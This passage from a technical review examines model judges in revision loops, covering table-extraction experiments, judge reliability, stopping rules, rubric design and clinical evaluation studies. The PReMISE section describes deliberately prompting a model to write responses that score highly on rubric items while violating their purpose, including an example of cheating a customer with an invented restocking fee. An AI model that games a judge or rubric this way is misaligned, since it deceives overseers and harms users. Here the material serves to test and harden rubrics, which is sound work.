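The rankings also changed when the same judge scored the same drafts again. Kim ran Gemini three more times on 39 tables. All three scores matched for 68.6% of drafts, but agreement on the ranking of a table's eight drafts, measured by Kendall's W, averaged only 0.36. W is 1 for identical rankings and averages about 0.33 for three unrelated rankings, so the order was barely more stable than chance (although frequent ties can also lower W). Over the original scoring and the three repeats, recovery on these tables ranged from −42% to −6%. A single recovery figure from this judge is therefore weak evidence, and it's safer to rely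 on the pattern across judges and tie rules.

The loop may have produced poor candidates because each was copied from the last. Kim therefore generated eight drafts independently, with no feedback, for each of 40 tables. The judge's choices were still indistinguishable from random ones, though a sample of 40 tables could easily miss a modest advantage.

Kim also simulated more cautious rules on the existing drafts. One replaced the accepted draft only if a later draft scored at least 20 points higher. On OmniDocBench, this changed 27 tables and gained 0.012, or 44.5% of the oracle's gain, so large score differences were somewhat informative there. On FinTabNet, it changed 12 tables and lost 0.002, and the only margins that avoided a loss accepted no revisions. Kim picked the 20-point margin after seeing the results, so the OmniDocBench gain needs to be tested on new data. Another rule, stopping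 at the first draft with no reported errors, lost 0.016 on FinTabNet.

### Why agreement across inputs doesn't rank drafts

These results seem hard to reconcile with *Beyond String Matching* (Horn and Keuper, 2026), which found that model judges' scores had a correlation of 0.93 with the average ratings of three people, over 518 pairs of correct and extracted tables. Kim asked the judges nearly the same central question, whether a reader could reconstruct the original from the extracted table alone. Yet none of Kim's five judge configurations had a rank correlation with TEDS above 0.13.

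Horn and Keuper's judges saw the correct table, which makes the task much easier. Their correlation also covers many tables and 21 extraction programs, some far better than others, while Kim's judge had to rank similar drafts of one table. An invented example shows that this second difference can matter a great deal.

| Table | Draft | TEDS | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean print | A | 0.95 | 90 |
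| Clean print | B | 0.90 | 95 |
| Blurred scan | A | 0.50 | 50 |
| Blurred scan | B | 0.45 | 55 |

The judge picks the worse of the two drafts for both the clean print and the blurred scan, even though its scores have a 0.97 correlation with TEDS across all four drafts. The correlation is high because the judge distinguishes the clean print from the blurred scan.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this effect on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 scored four answers to each prompt from 0 to 100. The reference was a quality score supplied with the data. Landesberg takes that score as given, so it is weaker ground truth than an answer key.

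The judge's score for answer $i$ to prompt $x$ splits into the average for that prompt and the answer's deviation from it:

$$S_{x,i} = \mu_x^S + \varepsilon_{x,i}^S.$$

The reference score splits in the same way. Only the deviations matter for choosing an answer, because $\mu_x^S$ is the same for all four answers. The ordinary correlation was 0.47, which many teams would accept, but the correlation between deviations was 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% in the judge's, so the ordinary correlation mostly reflected which prompts had good answers.

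The judge also gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. Its choices recovered 21.0% of the oracle's gain over random choice, and it picked the best answer 31.6% of the time. The 21.0% is close to Kim's 24.5% and 19.4%, which use the same baseline, but the tasks and judges differ so much that the match may be a coincidence.

Some judges are much better at selection than others. When Landesberg compared five judges on 500 of the prompts, recovery ranged from 18.6% for Llama-3.3-70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2, and the judges with stronger correlations within prompts generally recovered more. The choice of test answers can also make a judge look better than it is. Adding one deliberately unhelpful answer per prompt raised GPT-5's correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, though it ranked the other answers no better. A developer should therefore test a judge on drafts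 that are as similar to each other as the ones the loop produces.

### Pointwise and pairwise scoring

In pointwise scoring, the judge scores each draft separately. In pairwise scoring, it sees two drafts and picks the better one, which should reveal preferences hidden by equal scores. Landesberg had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers both ways. With pairwise scoring, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. When the pointwise scores were tied but one answer was better according to the reference, the pairwise judge picked that answer 78.5% of the time. So in this test, the judge could often tell apart answers it had scored equally.

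That improvement is for choosing between two answers, and 500 of the pairs included the deliberately unhelpful one. When choosing the best of four, comparing every pair recovered less than pointwise scoring. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, recovery was 26.2% with pointwise scoring and 12.3% with pairwise. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, it was 79.8% and 68.6%. The pairwise method also used at least twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and GPT-5's pointwise recovery here is very different from its 21.0% on the main benchmark, so I wouldn't rely on either percentage by itself.

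Pairwise scoring didn't make Kim's judge reliable either. Kim ran a knockout tournament among each table's eight drafts and showed the judge every pair in both orders. The winners were 0.019 below the first drafts on FinTabNet, significantly worse than random choice, and 0.006 above them on OmniDocBench, about the same as with pointwise scores. Forcing a choice removes ties, but it helps only if the judge can tell which draft is better. When the two drafts differed, the judge's choice matched TEDS 48% to 49% of the time.

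### What revision did to the tables

Average TEDS on FinTabNet fell from 0.792 for the first draft to 0.772 for the eighth, and 44% of the fall came with the first revision. Revision made 41.6% of the tables worse and 23.9% better. On OmniDocBench, 25.7% of tables got worse and 20.6% got better, but the average hardly changed because the gains and losses cancelled out. Losses were severe (more than 0.10) for 11.8% of tables on FinTabNet and 4.4% on OmniDocBench. The judge gave some of the damaged tables perfect scores.

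Many of the judge's complaints conflicted with the datasets' markup rules. FinTabNet puts a section label such as "Assets" in an ordinary first-column cell. In one case, the judge flagged this as obscuring the table's hierarchy, and the generator turned the label into a full-width heading, the same change that lost 0.17 in the small example. Kim checked 48 complaints about 40 FinTabNet first drafts. A language model labelled 28 of them inconsistent with the correct HTML and 12 as real errors, while Kim's own blinded labels gave 34 and 8. Most of the inconsistent complaints concerned conventions rather than misread content, because the judge had the picture of the table but not the rules for marking it up.

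To test whether the feedback caused the losses, Kim ran a version of the no-report control in which the generator saw its last draft and a general instruction to improve it. On the 99 FinTabNet tables that both runs completed, the average loss was 0.0122 with or without feedback.

Feedback helped some tables and hurt others by similar amounts, which is why the averages were equal. Drafts changed in 46% of revisions with feedback and 16% without, and the two runs' results for a single table differed by 0.04 on average. The loss without feedback was also hard to reproduce. Two later runs without feedback had average changes of 0.0000 and +0.0007, and the loss was only 0.003 in another run on all 476 tables, compared with 0.020 in the original feedback loop. Kim doesn't consider the 0.003 and 0.020 losses fairly comparable, because the runs took place at different times, possibly on different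 servers. The control shows that rewriting alone can damage a table, but not how much of the original loss came from the feedback.

### Telling the generator to preserve structure

If rewriting is itself a risk, the generator might do less harm if told to leave most of the table alone. Kim tested this by having it revise the same first drafts with and without a preservation instruction, giving no feedback in either case. The instruction was to keep the previous HTML unless the picture clearly showed a mistake, and not to change rows, columns, merged cells or empty cells needlessly.

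Severe losses fell from 17 to 4 of the 476 FinTabNet tables, a statistically significant reduction, and from 6 to 2 of the 272 OmniDocBench tables, which could be chance. Average TEDS was no higher than for the first drafts. The instruction is best understood as protection against harm from the loop, and keeping the first draft gives the same protection without any extra work.

The instruction may also stop working when the generator receives the judge's complaints. In a smaller experiment on 99 FinTabNet tables, the instruction cut severe losses from 8 to 1 without feedback. With feedback, there were 12 severe losses with the instruction and 11 without it. One possible reason is that the generator treats a complaint as the clear evidence of a mistake that the instruction requires. Kim calls this result exploratory, partly because some conditions produced more unreadable outputs than others.

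A program could enforce preservation more strictly by rejecting any revision that alters the table's structure. In the 99-table feedback run, 23 of 27 severe drops between consecutive drafts involved a structural change, so this check could have blocked most of them. But only 27% of structural changes led to a drop of more than 0.05, and the check would also block useful repairs. Kim recommends such a check but didn't test one in a loop.

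### The metric and the choice of generator

Some of the measured damage may not matter to a reader. In Horn and Keuper's study, TEDS had a correlation of only 0.68 with human ratings, compared with 0.93 for the judges. They point out that a lost decimal point barely changes TEDS, while harmless differences in markup can lower it a lot. Kim had no human ratings of the drafts. The structure-only version of TEDS also fell in the damaged examples, which Kim takes as evidence of real structural damage. But that version also penalises a merged heading, so a lower score doesn't establish that the damage would matter to a reader. *GriTS* (2022) compares tables as grids of cells instead of HTML trees, but its correlation with human ratings in Horn and Keuper's study was only slightly higher, at 0.70.

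A developer whose software needs section labels in the first column would count a merged heading as a real error, and should state that rule in both the generator's and the judge's instructions. Kim's judges had only a prompt and the picture, without a correct table or training for the task, so the results don't cover judges trained on labelled examples or loops that can run a test.

The main experiment also used one generator. Kim tried five others on 100 FinTabNet tables, with the same Gemini judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 started at 0.568 and gained 0.092 over the loop, and the judge's choice among its drafts beat random selection under all three tie rules. Kimi K2.6 started at 0.856 and lost 0.064. The other three showed no significant change. This fits the earlier calculation of fixes and breaks, because revision can fix more and break less when the first draft is weak.

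## How many rounds of revision help

In most experiments that count rounds, the first revision brings most of the gain. Later rounds fix a few more answers but break nearly as many, and the best place to stop varies by task. Some loops make the output worse from the start. Results on IFEval fell in each of three rounds with a blind judge, and the FinTabNet tables tended to get worse over eight drafts.

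### The dispute over self-correction

*Self-Refine* (Madaan et al., 2023) reported gains from revision. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) found that models did not reliably correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse. Reitich reanalysed the GPT-4 results from Huang et al.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. *Self-Refine* reported its large gain on dialogue that GPT-4 itself rated, and almost no gain on maths. So neither paper gives much reason to expect a model to correct its own maths unaided. The open question was how far the gains on other tasks could be trusted.

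Both papers tested models that are long out of date. Newer experiments also separate the parts of the loop better, because they vary the source of the feedback. *SEPAL* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted rounds of criticism and revision on questions with known answers, and *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) counted them on open-ended writing. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) had models revise without any criticism. *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) repeated the review but left out the revision. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, a program supplied the criticism, so all of it was correct.

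| Task | Source of feedback | Measure | Effect of more rounds | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice and yes/no questions | Model judge | Answer key | +3.3 points from one revision, +0.4 from three more | Ren and colleagues |
| Writing requests | Model judge with a rubric | Score from another model | Most of the gain within two revisions | Zhao and colleagues |
| Multiple-choice maths | None | Answer key | No further gain after the first revision | Tao and colleagues |
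| Finding errors in code, documents and scripts | Second review, with no revision | Planted errors | A few more errors found, many more false alarms | Song |
| Rules on length, wording and structure | Program | The same program | Large gains for some models, endless repetition in others | *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* |

### What each round added

Ren and colleagues tested five open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on five question datasets. Three generator-judge pairs worked on each question without seeing one another's answers. One pair was told to answer directly, one to start from evidence, and one to check the alternatives. Each generator revised its answer four times on its own judge's advice, and a majority vote combined the three answers. This is how often the vote was right after each revision, averaged over all models and datasets.

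| Revisions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers (%) | 72.59 | 75.91 | 76.23 | 76.27 | 76.31 |

The first revision added 3.3 points, 89.2% of the final gain. Each revision takes six model calls per question, one for each judge and one for each generator, and the remaining 0.4 points took another 18 calls. Gemma and Phi peaked after two revisions, Llama and Qwen after three, and Mistral after four, although the differences are small and each comes from a single run.

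Ren and colleagues used answer keys to find out which advice led the generator to the right answer, then trained the judges to prefer that advice. But untrained judges already raised accuracy by 3.4 points over the unrevised answers, and training them added only 0.57 points more.

It is harder to tell how much the advice itself contributed, because there was no control in which the generators tried again without it. The generators had instructions to give an "extremely brief justification", so a second attempt may have helped partly by giving them more room to reason. The gains were also uneven. Revision raised Phi's accuracy by 14.5 points on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, but slightly lowered Qwen's on two other datasets.

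Zhao and colleagues found a similar curve for writing. In their loop, a judge scored each draft against a rubric made for that request, and the writer revised until the score reached a threshold or the budget ran out. If the budget ran out, the loop returned the highest-scoring draft. With two writer models, LongCat-Flash-Chat and Kimi-K2, most of the improvement came within three rounds and little came after five. These counts include the first draft, so three rounds means at most two revisions.

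A model, the benchmark's own critic, also did the final scoring. Elsewhere in the study, four experts rated some single drafts from specially trained writers, but no person checked whether the later drafts in the revision loop were better. The essay experiment showed how far a model's scores can diverge from readers' ratings.

The curve can also flatten while revision still helps, because drafts leave the loop as soon as they pass. At the default threshold of 0.9, six writers averaged between 0.68 and 2.45 revisions out of a possible four. Later rounds therefore revise only the drafts still below the threshold, and these may be too few to raise the average noticeably. The threshold and the revision limit have to be set together, because a high threshold with a low limit ends the loop before some drafts pass, and a low threshold leaves most of a high limit unused.

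### Revision with nothing new to read

Tao and colleagues compared two ways of getting a second answer from a model. The model either saw its previous answer and decided whether to keep it, or started afresh without seeing it. They ran each version ten times on three tasks: matching maths answers to explanations, answering questions about the timing of events, and predicting the star rating of a film review. The first four columns show the percentage of right answers, and the last two the mean squared error of the rating, where lower is better.

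| Model | Maths, fresh | Maths, revised | Timing, fresh | Timing, revised | Rating error, fresh | Rating error, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 73.8 | 74.2 | 47.1 | 47.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 76.7 | 76.2 | 49.4 | 49.0 | 1.97 | 2.24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9 | 80.9 | 53.0 | 54.8 | 1.59 | 2.05 |
| GPT-4o | 79.4 | 79.2 | 52.6 | 52.8 | 1.74 | 2.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.7 | 95.4 | 54.0 | 53.6 | 1.81 | 1.96 |

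On maths and timing, revised answers were about as accurate as fresh ones. Only Claude's differences were statistically significant, with revised answers more accurate on timing and less accurate on maths. The timing improvement is significant by Tao and colleagues' own test, although they write that revision never produced a significant improvement. On film ratings, revision made every model worse. Two newer models did not benefit on the maths task either. GPT-5-mini went from 96.8% to 96.4% after revision, and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%.

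Part of the harm came from the prompt, which presented the earlier answer as another annotator's and asked the model to agree or disagree. When the researchers instead told the models to change a film rating only if they found a specific error, the models made far fewer changes and did less harm, but still some. A loop whose instructions require an edit in every round may have the same problem.

When GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 revised their own maths answers up to five times, the gains stopped immediately. Showing a model a stronger model's answer helped only in the first round.

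Tao and colleagues explain this with information theory. Let $X$ be the question, $Y$ the right answer and $A_1$ the model's first answer. The model produces $A_1$ from $X$ and chance alone, so for anyone who already has the question, the first answer adds no information about the right one:

$$I(Y; A_1 \mid X) = 0.$$

They conclude that revision can't reduce uncertainty without outside information. The equation is correct, but the conclusion holds only for a reasoner that has already extracted everything the question contains. Real models haven't, so a second pass can catch an arithmetic error, for example. In the experiment by Ren and colleagues, the judges had no tools or answer keys while answering, yet accuracy rose by more than three points. Those models were much smaller and gave hurried first answers, which probably left more errors for a second pass to fix.

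### When the judge reviews again

A longer loop also uses the judge more often, and Song measured how this affects the judge's reports. Song used the same 30 pieces of work and the same reviewer, Claude Opus 4.6, as in the earlier experiment on fresh sessions. One version stopped after a single review. The other three added a second review in a new session, where the reviewer was given only the piece, the piece with follow-up questions from the first review, or the piece with those questions and an author's answers. Each piece contained five planted errors, and the table gives averages per piece.

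| Second review | Planted errors found | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.64 | 5.23 | 0.376 |
| Piece only | 3.10 | 9.70 | 0.263 |
| Piece and questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 0.293 |
| Piece, questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 0.303 |

(These F1 scores come from an improved matching program, so they aren't comparable with those in the earlier experiment.)

The drop in F1 somewhat exaggerates the harm, because the calculation penalises reporting the same real error twice. Without that penalty, the gap between one review and the full exchange of questions and answers shrinks from about 0.07 to 0.04. False alarms are the more serious problem. In the full exchange, the second review reported an additional 0.37 real errors and 3.24 false alarms per piece, so only about 10% of its new complaints were correct, compared with about 34% of those in a single review.

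In the earlier example, more than a quarter of the judge's complaints had to be correct for revision to improve the work. By that standard, acting on a first review like Song's would help, but acting on the second review's new complaints would make the work worse.

Song's reviewers read the same unrevised text twice. In a loop, the generator would have fixed some of the errors before the second review, leaving even fewer to find, although it might also have introduced new ones. The study has a single author and tested one model. It would also count any real flaw that Song hadn't planted as a false alarm.

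Song also saw reviewers shift their attention from the document to the conversation about it. In one pilot case, three of the four new complaints were about the author's answers. The pilot prompt had asked the reviewer to check those answers, which partly explains the shift. After Song told reviewers to look only for errors in the document, false alarms in the pilot fell only from 11.4 to 10.5 per document. Reviewers who saw only the document raised the most false alarms, so leaving out the conversation isn't a complete remedy either.

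### When the feedback is perfect

A loop can also fail because the generator doesn't use good feedback. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* isolates this failure. Generators differed widely in how often they succeeded, even when they revised the same drafts. On the length tasks, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded within eight revisions 84.6% of the time when starting from Qwen3 14B's drafts, while Qwen3 14B succeeded only 15.8% of the time.

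The generator produced an exact copy of an earlier draft in most failed runs, including 85% of those on length, 79% on wording and 90% on structure. In each group, about half or more of the failures ended with three identical drafts in a row. The strongest models seldom failed, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 succeeded at least 98.8% of the time on every type of task.

The researchers tested whether the long record of failed attempts keeps the generator stuck. On the length tasks, they deleted the earlier dialogue but kept the current draft and its list of violations. This raised the share of next drafts that were new by 42 percentage points for Llama and 49 points for another model, GLM-4 9B. But final success rose by only 11 points for Llama, to 21.7%, and 5 points for GLM-4 9B, to 8.3%. With some other models and tasks, deleting the history made repetition more common.

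Tao and colleagues found the same weakness with less detailed feedback. They used an answer key to tell each model whether its maths answer was wrong, without revealing the right one. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41% of its wrong answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%, but Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B corrected only 17% each, about half the rate expected from guessing at random among the three remaining options. A better judge would not have helped those two much with their wrong answers, because the feedback had already identified every one.

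A program can easily detect repeated drafts. Among runs still unfinished after four revisions, those that had repeated more drafts were much less likely to succeed in the next four, even after the researchers adjusted for how far the draft was from its target. An exact repeat is therefore a sensible signal to stop and try another generator or ask a person, although this result doesn't prove that repetition causes failure.

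### A stopping rule from repairs and breaks

For loops that keep producing new drafts, a stopping rule has to weigh repairs against breaks. Let $R_t$ be the share of all questions that were wrong at first and are right after revision $t$, and let $B_t$ be the share that were right at first and are wrong after revision $t$. If $A_t$ is the accuracy after revision $t$, continuing from revision $s$ to revision $t$ changes it by the added repairs minus the added breaks:

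$$A_t - A_s = (R_t - R_s) - (B_t - B_s).$$

Ren and colleagues report both shares.

| | After revision 1 | After revision 4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired (% of all questions) | 6.50 | 7.79 | +1.29 |
| Broken (% of all questions) | 3.19 | 4.07 | +0.89 |
| Net gain | 3.32 | 3.72 | +0.40 |

(Some differences are off by 0.01 because of rounding.) The first revision broke 49 answers for every 100 it repaired. Over the next three revisions, the number of broken answers grew by 69 for every 100 added repairs.

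Extra calls also cost money, and some breaks do more harm than the errors that revision fixes. If the refund loop corrects one reply's vague wording but makes up a return address in another, the shop is worse off. Let $w$ be the cost of a break relative to the value of a repair, and $c$ the cost of the extra rounds per question in the same units. The loop should continue only if

$$(R_t - R_s) - w(B_t - B_s) > c.$$

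If we ignore the number of calls, the first revision is worthwhile as long as a break does less than about twice as much harm as a repair does good, since $6.50/3.19 = 2.04$. For the three later revisions, the limit is $1.29/0.89 = 1.45$. But the number of calls matters too. On 1,000 questions, the first revision adds about 33 right answers for 6,000 calls, and the next three together add four for 18,000 calls.

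The tasks behind these averages differed. The total gain on BoolQ grew from 5.68 points after the first revision to 6.91 after the fourth. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems, it shrank from 4.02 to 3.33. Always making four revisions would therefore lose 0.69 points on BBH compared with stopping after one, while always stopping after one would lose 1.23 points on BoolQ compared with making four.

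One possible reason is that changing a wrong answer to a yes/no question always makes it right, while changing a wrong answer to a problem with several options may only replace it with another wrong one. The decline on BBH may also be due to chance, because it amounts to about nine questions per model in a single run. However, the length, wording and structure tasks in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* support the same conclusion. Several models were still improving on length near the eighth revision, while most of the gains on wording came early.

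It makes sense, then, to estimate repairs and breaks separately for each task, using questions with known answers. But detecting small gains takes many questions. If revision repairs a share $r$ of the answers and breaks a share $b$, the standard error of the net gain over $n$ questions is roughly $\sqrt{(r+b)/n}$. Making the net gain twice its standard error takes about 350 questions for the first revision and more than 5,000 for the three later ones. A developer with a few hundred checked answers can find out whether one revision helps but will rarely have the evidence to justify a fourth.

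### A further round or a fresh draft

A developer could also spend the extra calls on new drafts. One draft followed by one round of criticism and rewriting takes three calls, the same as three independent drafts combined by a majority vote. (The cost in tokens differs, because the later calls in a loop have more to read.)

Suppose 70% of first drafts are right, and one round repairs 24% of the wrong ones and breaks 4% of the right ones, roughly the first-round rates that Ren and colleagues found. Revision then gives

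$$0.70 + 0.30(0.24) - 0.70(0.04) = 0.744.$$

By the earlier formula for a vote among judges, a vote among three drafts is correct 78.4% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 71.4% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Voting and revision are equally accurate at a correlation of about 0.2. Drafts from the same model often share mistakes, so voting on fresh drafts isn't always better than revising.

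Tao and colleagues recommend independent samples over repeated self-revision. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because it compared one revised answer with one fresh answer and didn't test a vote among many. But if the two are equally accurate, the fresh one is probably more useful in a vote, because the first answer hasn't influenced it. Song's results support the same choice for reviews. Keeping only the complaints that appeared in at least two of three separate reviews gave an F1 of 0.393, compared with 0.303 for the full exchange, which took four calls, but this was only slightly better than the 0.376 from a single review. Ren and colleagues didn't compare their loop with an equal number of fresh answers, so their gains don't show that revision was the best use of the calls.

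Voting works when answers can match exactly, as with a number or a multiple-choice option. Three drafts of a letter to a customer will all differ, so something has to choose among them, and a judge's choice may be no better than the first draft, as happened with the tables. Fresh drafts also can't supply information that the generator lacks. If a judge has run a test or looked up a policy that the generator hasn't seen, a revision can use what the judge found, whereas three fresh drafts may all repeat the same mistake.

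## Writing and testing rubrics: clinical answers, contracts and code

A judge's scores depend on its rubric as well as on the model and the source it can see. A rubric item such as "Is the answer accurate?" leaves the judge to decide what counts as accurate and how many points to deduct for each mistake. More specific items leave less for the judge to decide, but they also need testing, because a judge can agree with experts on one item and fail completely on the next. Rewriting a rubric can make a judge worse, especially when a program does the rewriting and keeps any change that raises a score.

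### Turning a vague item into checkable ones

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, gives five pass-or-fail tests for a rubric item. The item should measure a single behaviour, and its scoring conditions shouldn't contradict each other. The judge should be able to apply the item using only what the judge has been shown. The item should also be concrete about what earns a high or low score, and clear about which answers it applies to.

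For the online shop, "Is the answer accurate?" fails the first of these tests because it covers the remedy, the deadline and every other claim at once. It also doesn't tell the judge what a low score means. The shop could replace it with three items:

1. Does the reply offer the remedy that the policy gives for this purchase?
2. If the reply states a deadline for returns, is it the policy's deadline?
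3. Do the policy and the customer's message support every other factual claim in the reply? Quote any claim that they don't support.

Here is how three replies about the opened headphones would do.

| Reply | Right remedy? | Right deadline? | Other claims supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We will refund you in full." | no | none stated | yes |
| "You can have store credit if you return them within 60 days." | yes | no | yes |
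| "You can have store credit, and it will arrive within two days." | yes | none stated | no |

A judge asked for one accuracy score might give all three a middling mark. The generator can use the separate answers to work out which words to change. The shop shouldn't simply average the answers, though, because a reply with the wrong remedy is unusable however many other items it passes. Roy and colleagues' repairs for weak rubrics include a rule that strength on one point can't make up for failure on another, and a cap on the score when there is a serious defect.

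An item can pass all five tests and still be easy to satisfy dishonestly. To measure this, Roy and colleagues had one model write responses meant to score highly on an item while violating its purpose. A judge scored each response from 0 to 10. A third model, without access to the score or the trick, classified each response as a genuine success or an exploit. The fool rate is the share of responses that both scored at least 7 and were classified as exploits.

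Their initial rubrics had a fool rate of 46.4%. They then edited the items, keeping an edit only if it lowered the fool rate on development data without reducing agreement between judges. This lowered the rate to 36.0%. When they dropped the agreement requirement, the rate fell to 29.9%, but agreement fell from 0.531 to 0.488 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. Although the edits made the rubrics harder to game, they did not help the judge predict which of two responses people preferred. It was right 65.0% of the time before the edits and 64.9% after them.

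These rates are rough, because a majority of three human raters confirmed only 72.7% of the exploits that the third model identified. The shop could still easily use the method by asking a model to write a reply that passes the first item but cheats the customer, perhaps by offering store credit minus an invented restocking fee. That reply should fail the third item. If it passes, the shop will know that the third item needs fixing.

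Agreement between judges is a poor substitute for this test. Two of the rubric sources that Roy and colleagues compared had almost the same agreement, 0.558 and 0.582, but their fool rates were 51.7% and 33.0%, respectively.

### Separate items, scales and anchored levels

Separate rubric items let a developer see what the judge is responding to. Scoring each item in its own call helps keep the judge's general impression from affecting every score, but it costs more.

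A yes-or-no answer suits a fact such as the remedy. thenote.app's *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models*, a short summary of research on AI health advice, reports that raters agreed more often on detailed yes-or-no items than on rating scales, and took less than half as long. But for qualities that come in degrees, a scale works better if each level has a description, known as an anchor.

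*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), which describes a system that improves its agents and their graders together, gives a good example. Its grader for mathematical olympiad proofs awards 7 points for a complete, rigorous proof, 6 for one with only a minor gap or arithmetic slip, 1 for substantial progress that falls well short of a proof, and 0 for no real progress or a fundamentally flawed argument. The scale has no scores between 1 and 6, so the grader can't default to a middle score such as 4 when a proof is hard to judge. A later revision aligned the grader with human grades by having it credit valid proofs that differ from the reference solution. The shop could define politeness scores in the same way, with 0 for a reply that blames the customer, 1 for one that only states the decision, and 2 for one that also explains what she can do next.

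### Clinical answers in Rwanda

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) gives strong evidence that trust in a judge has to be established item by item. The study compared five model judges with six Rwandan clinicians on 524 question-and-answer pairs. (It also refers to six answers per question and about 3,000 rated answers, so 524 seems to be the number of questions.) Community health workers wrote the questions as simulated requests for clinical advice, and five language models and local clinicians wrote the answers.

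The ratings came from an earlier project, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*. Two clinicians scored each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria: agreement with medical consensus, comprehension of the question, knowledge, reasoning, irrelevant content, omissions, severity of possible harm, likelihood of harm, clarity, understanding of local context, and demographic bias. They then discussed any scores more than one point apart, with a third clinician chairing. The model judges got the same rubric, four examples with human scores, and an instruction not to favour long answers.

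Williams and colleagues counted a judge as matching the clinicians on a criterion if there was a 95% probability that its average score was within 0.2 points of theirs. The last column of the table shows how much the odds of a higher rating rose when an answer was one standard deviation longer. For the clinicians, this figure was 1.20.

| Judge | Criteria matched, of 11 | Scores overall | Effect of length |
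|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | close to clinicians' | 2.57 |
| MedGemma | 3 | lenient | 1.11 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | harsh | 1.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | lenient | 3.38 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | lenient | 1.98 |

Claude's overall scores were the closest to the clinicians', partly because its slightly too generous scores on some criteria offset its slightly too strict scores on others. A developer who checked only the overall score would have missed both errors. The judges did worst on demographic bias and irrelevant content. The four criteria that Claude matched are shown only in a chart.

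Nearly all the judges gave every answer a perfect score on demographic bias, even though the clinicians found some, so those scores couldn't distinguish biased answers from unbiased ones. The same judges didn't fail in this way on understanding of local context, which seems closely related. Every judge except GPT-5 was too lenient on irrelevant content, but the judges were not as lenient on omissions. In a loop, that combination would encourage padding, because the judge's feedback would lead the generator to add missing facts but rarely to remove anything.

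Even a judge that matches the clinicians on a criterion may be unable to tell good answers from bad ones, because the test compares averages. If the clinicians' average score for clarity is 4, a judge that gives every answer a 4 passes. Williams and colleagues also measured agreement on individual answers, using the same kappa statistic that Bai and colleagues used for essays. It averaged 0.22 between a model and a clinician, 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.53 between two models. Since the clinicians also agreed little with each other, some of the models' shortfall reflects how hard the clinicians found the task. The clinicians also weren't neutral, as the odds of a higher rating were 2.65 times as great when a person had written the answer.

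Combining the judges helped only slightly. A weighted average of Claude, Gemini and MedGemma matched the clinicians on five criteria, but the researchers chose the weights to fit those clinicians' scores, so the weighted average might do worse on new answers. A plain average of all five judges matched the clinicians on only one criterion. When the text was in Kinyarwanda instead of English, MedGemma's average scores were 0.24 points further from the clinicians', and GPT-5's were 0.12 points further.

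The judges are all from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The 2025 judges are tempting to use because even the most expensive cost about $0.12 per answer, compared with $9.17 for a clinician. It makes sense to test a judge on each criterion separately, in each language, and to have people grade the criteria on which it fails.

Other medical studies have found much closer agreement. Williams and colleagues contrast their results with HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria. HealthBench uses yes-or-no items that clinicians wrote for each case, such as whether an answer gives the right dose. That may be why its judge did better, but the cases, clinicians and statistics also differed. Scoring the Rwandan answers with both kinds of rubric would settle the question, but nobody has done so yet.

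### Agreement beyond chance

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) is a trade-press summary of guidance on auditing model judges that Google published in October 2026. The guidance recommends scoring the same output several times to see how much the scores vary, comparing the judge with human experts using a measure that corrects for chance, and using several judges, either with each one scoring a single criterion or with different models scoring the same output.

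The second part matters most for a loop. Suppose 90 of 100 refund replies are right. A judge that approves everything agrees with the human labels 90% of the time, although it never finds an error. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected if the judge gave out its verdicts at random in the same proportions, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

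For this judge, both $p_o$ and $p_e$ are 0.9, so kappa is 0. Now take a judge that catches 6 of the 10 wrong replies and wrongly flags 6 of the 90 right ones. It also agrees with people 90% of the time. But it flags 12% of the replies and people flag 10%, so

$$p_e = 0.88(0.90) + 0.12(0.10) = 0.804,$$

and kappa is $0.096/0.196 = 0.49$. The two judges have the same raw agreement, and only the second can help a generator.

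Kappa also helps interpret published agreement figures. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports that a judge and physicians agreed on 93.1% of answers to patients' questions about surgery, with a kappa of 0.852. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 53%, so the judge's agreement with physicians was well above that level. The judge and the physicians sorted answers into the same four defined categories.

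The first and third parts of Google's guidance can help find problems but can't establish that a judge is right. In the Rwandan study, repeated runs of the same judge had a kappa of 0.90, but none of the judges matched the clinicians on even half the criteria. Consensus among models would also have been misleading, because the models agreed with one another far more than with the clinicians, and they all missed the demographic bias.

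### How a deleted rubric improved the measured error

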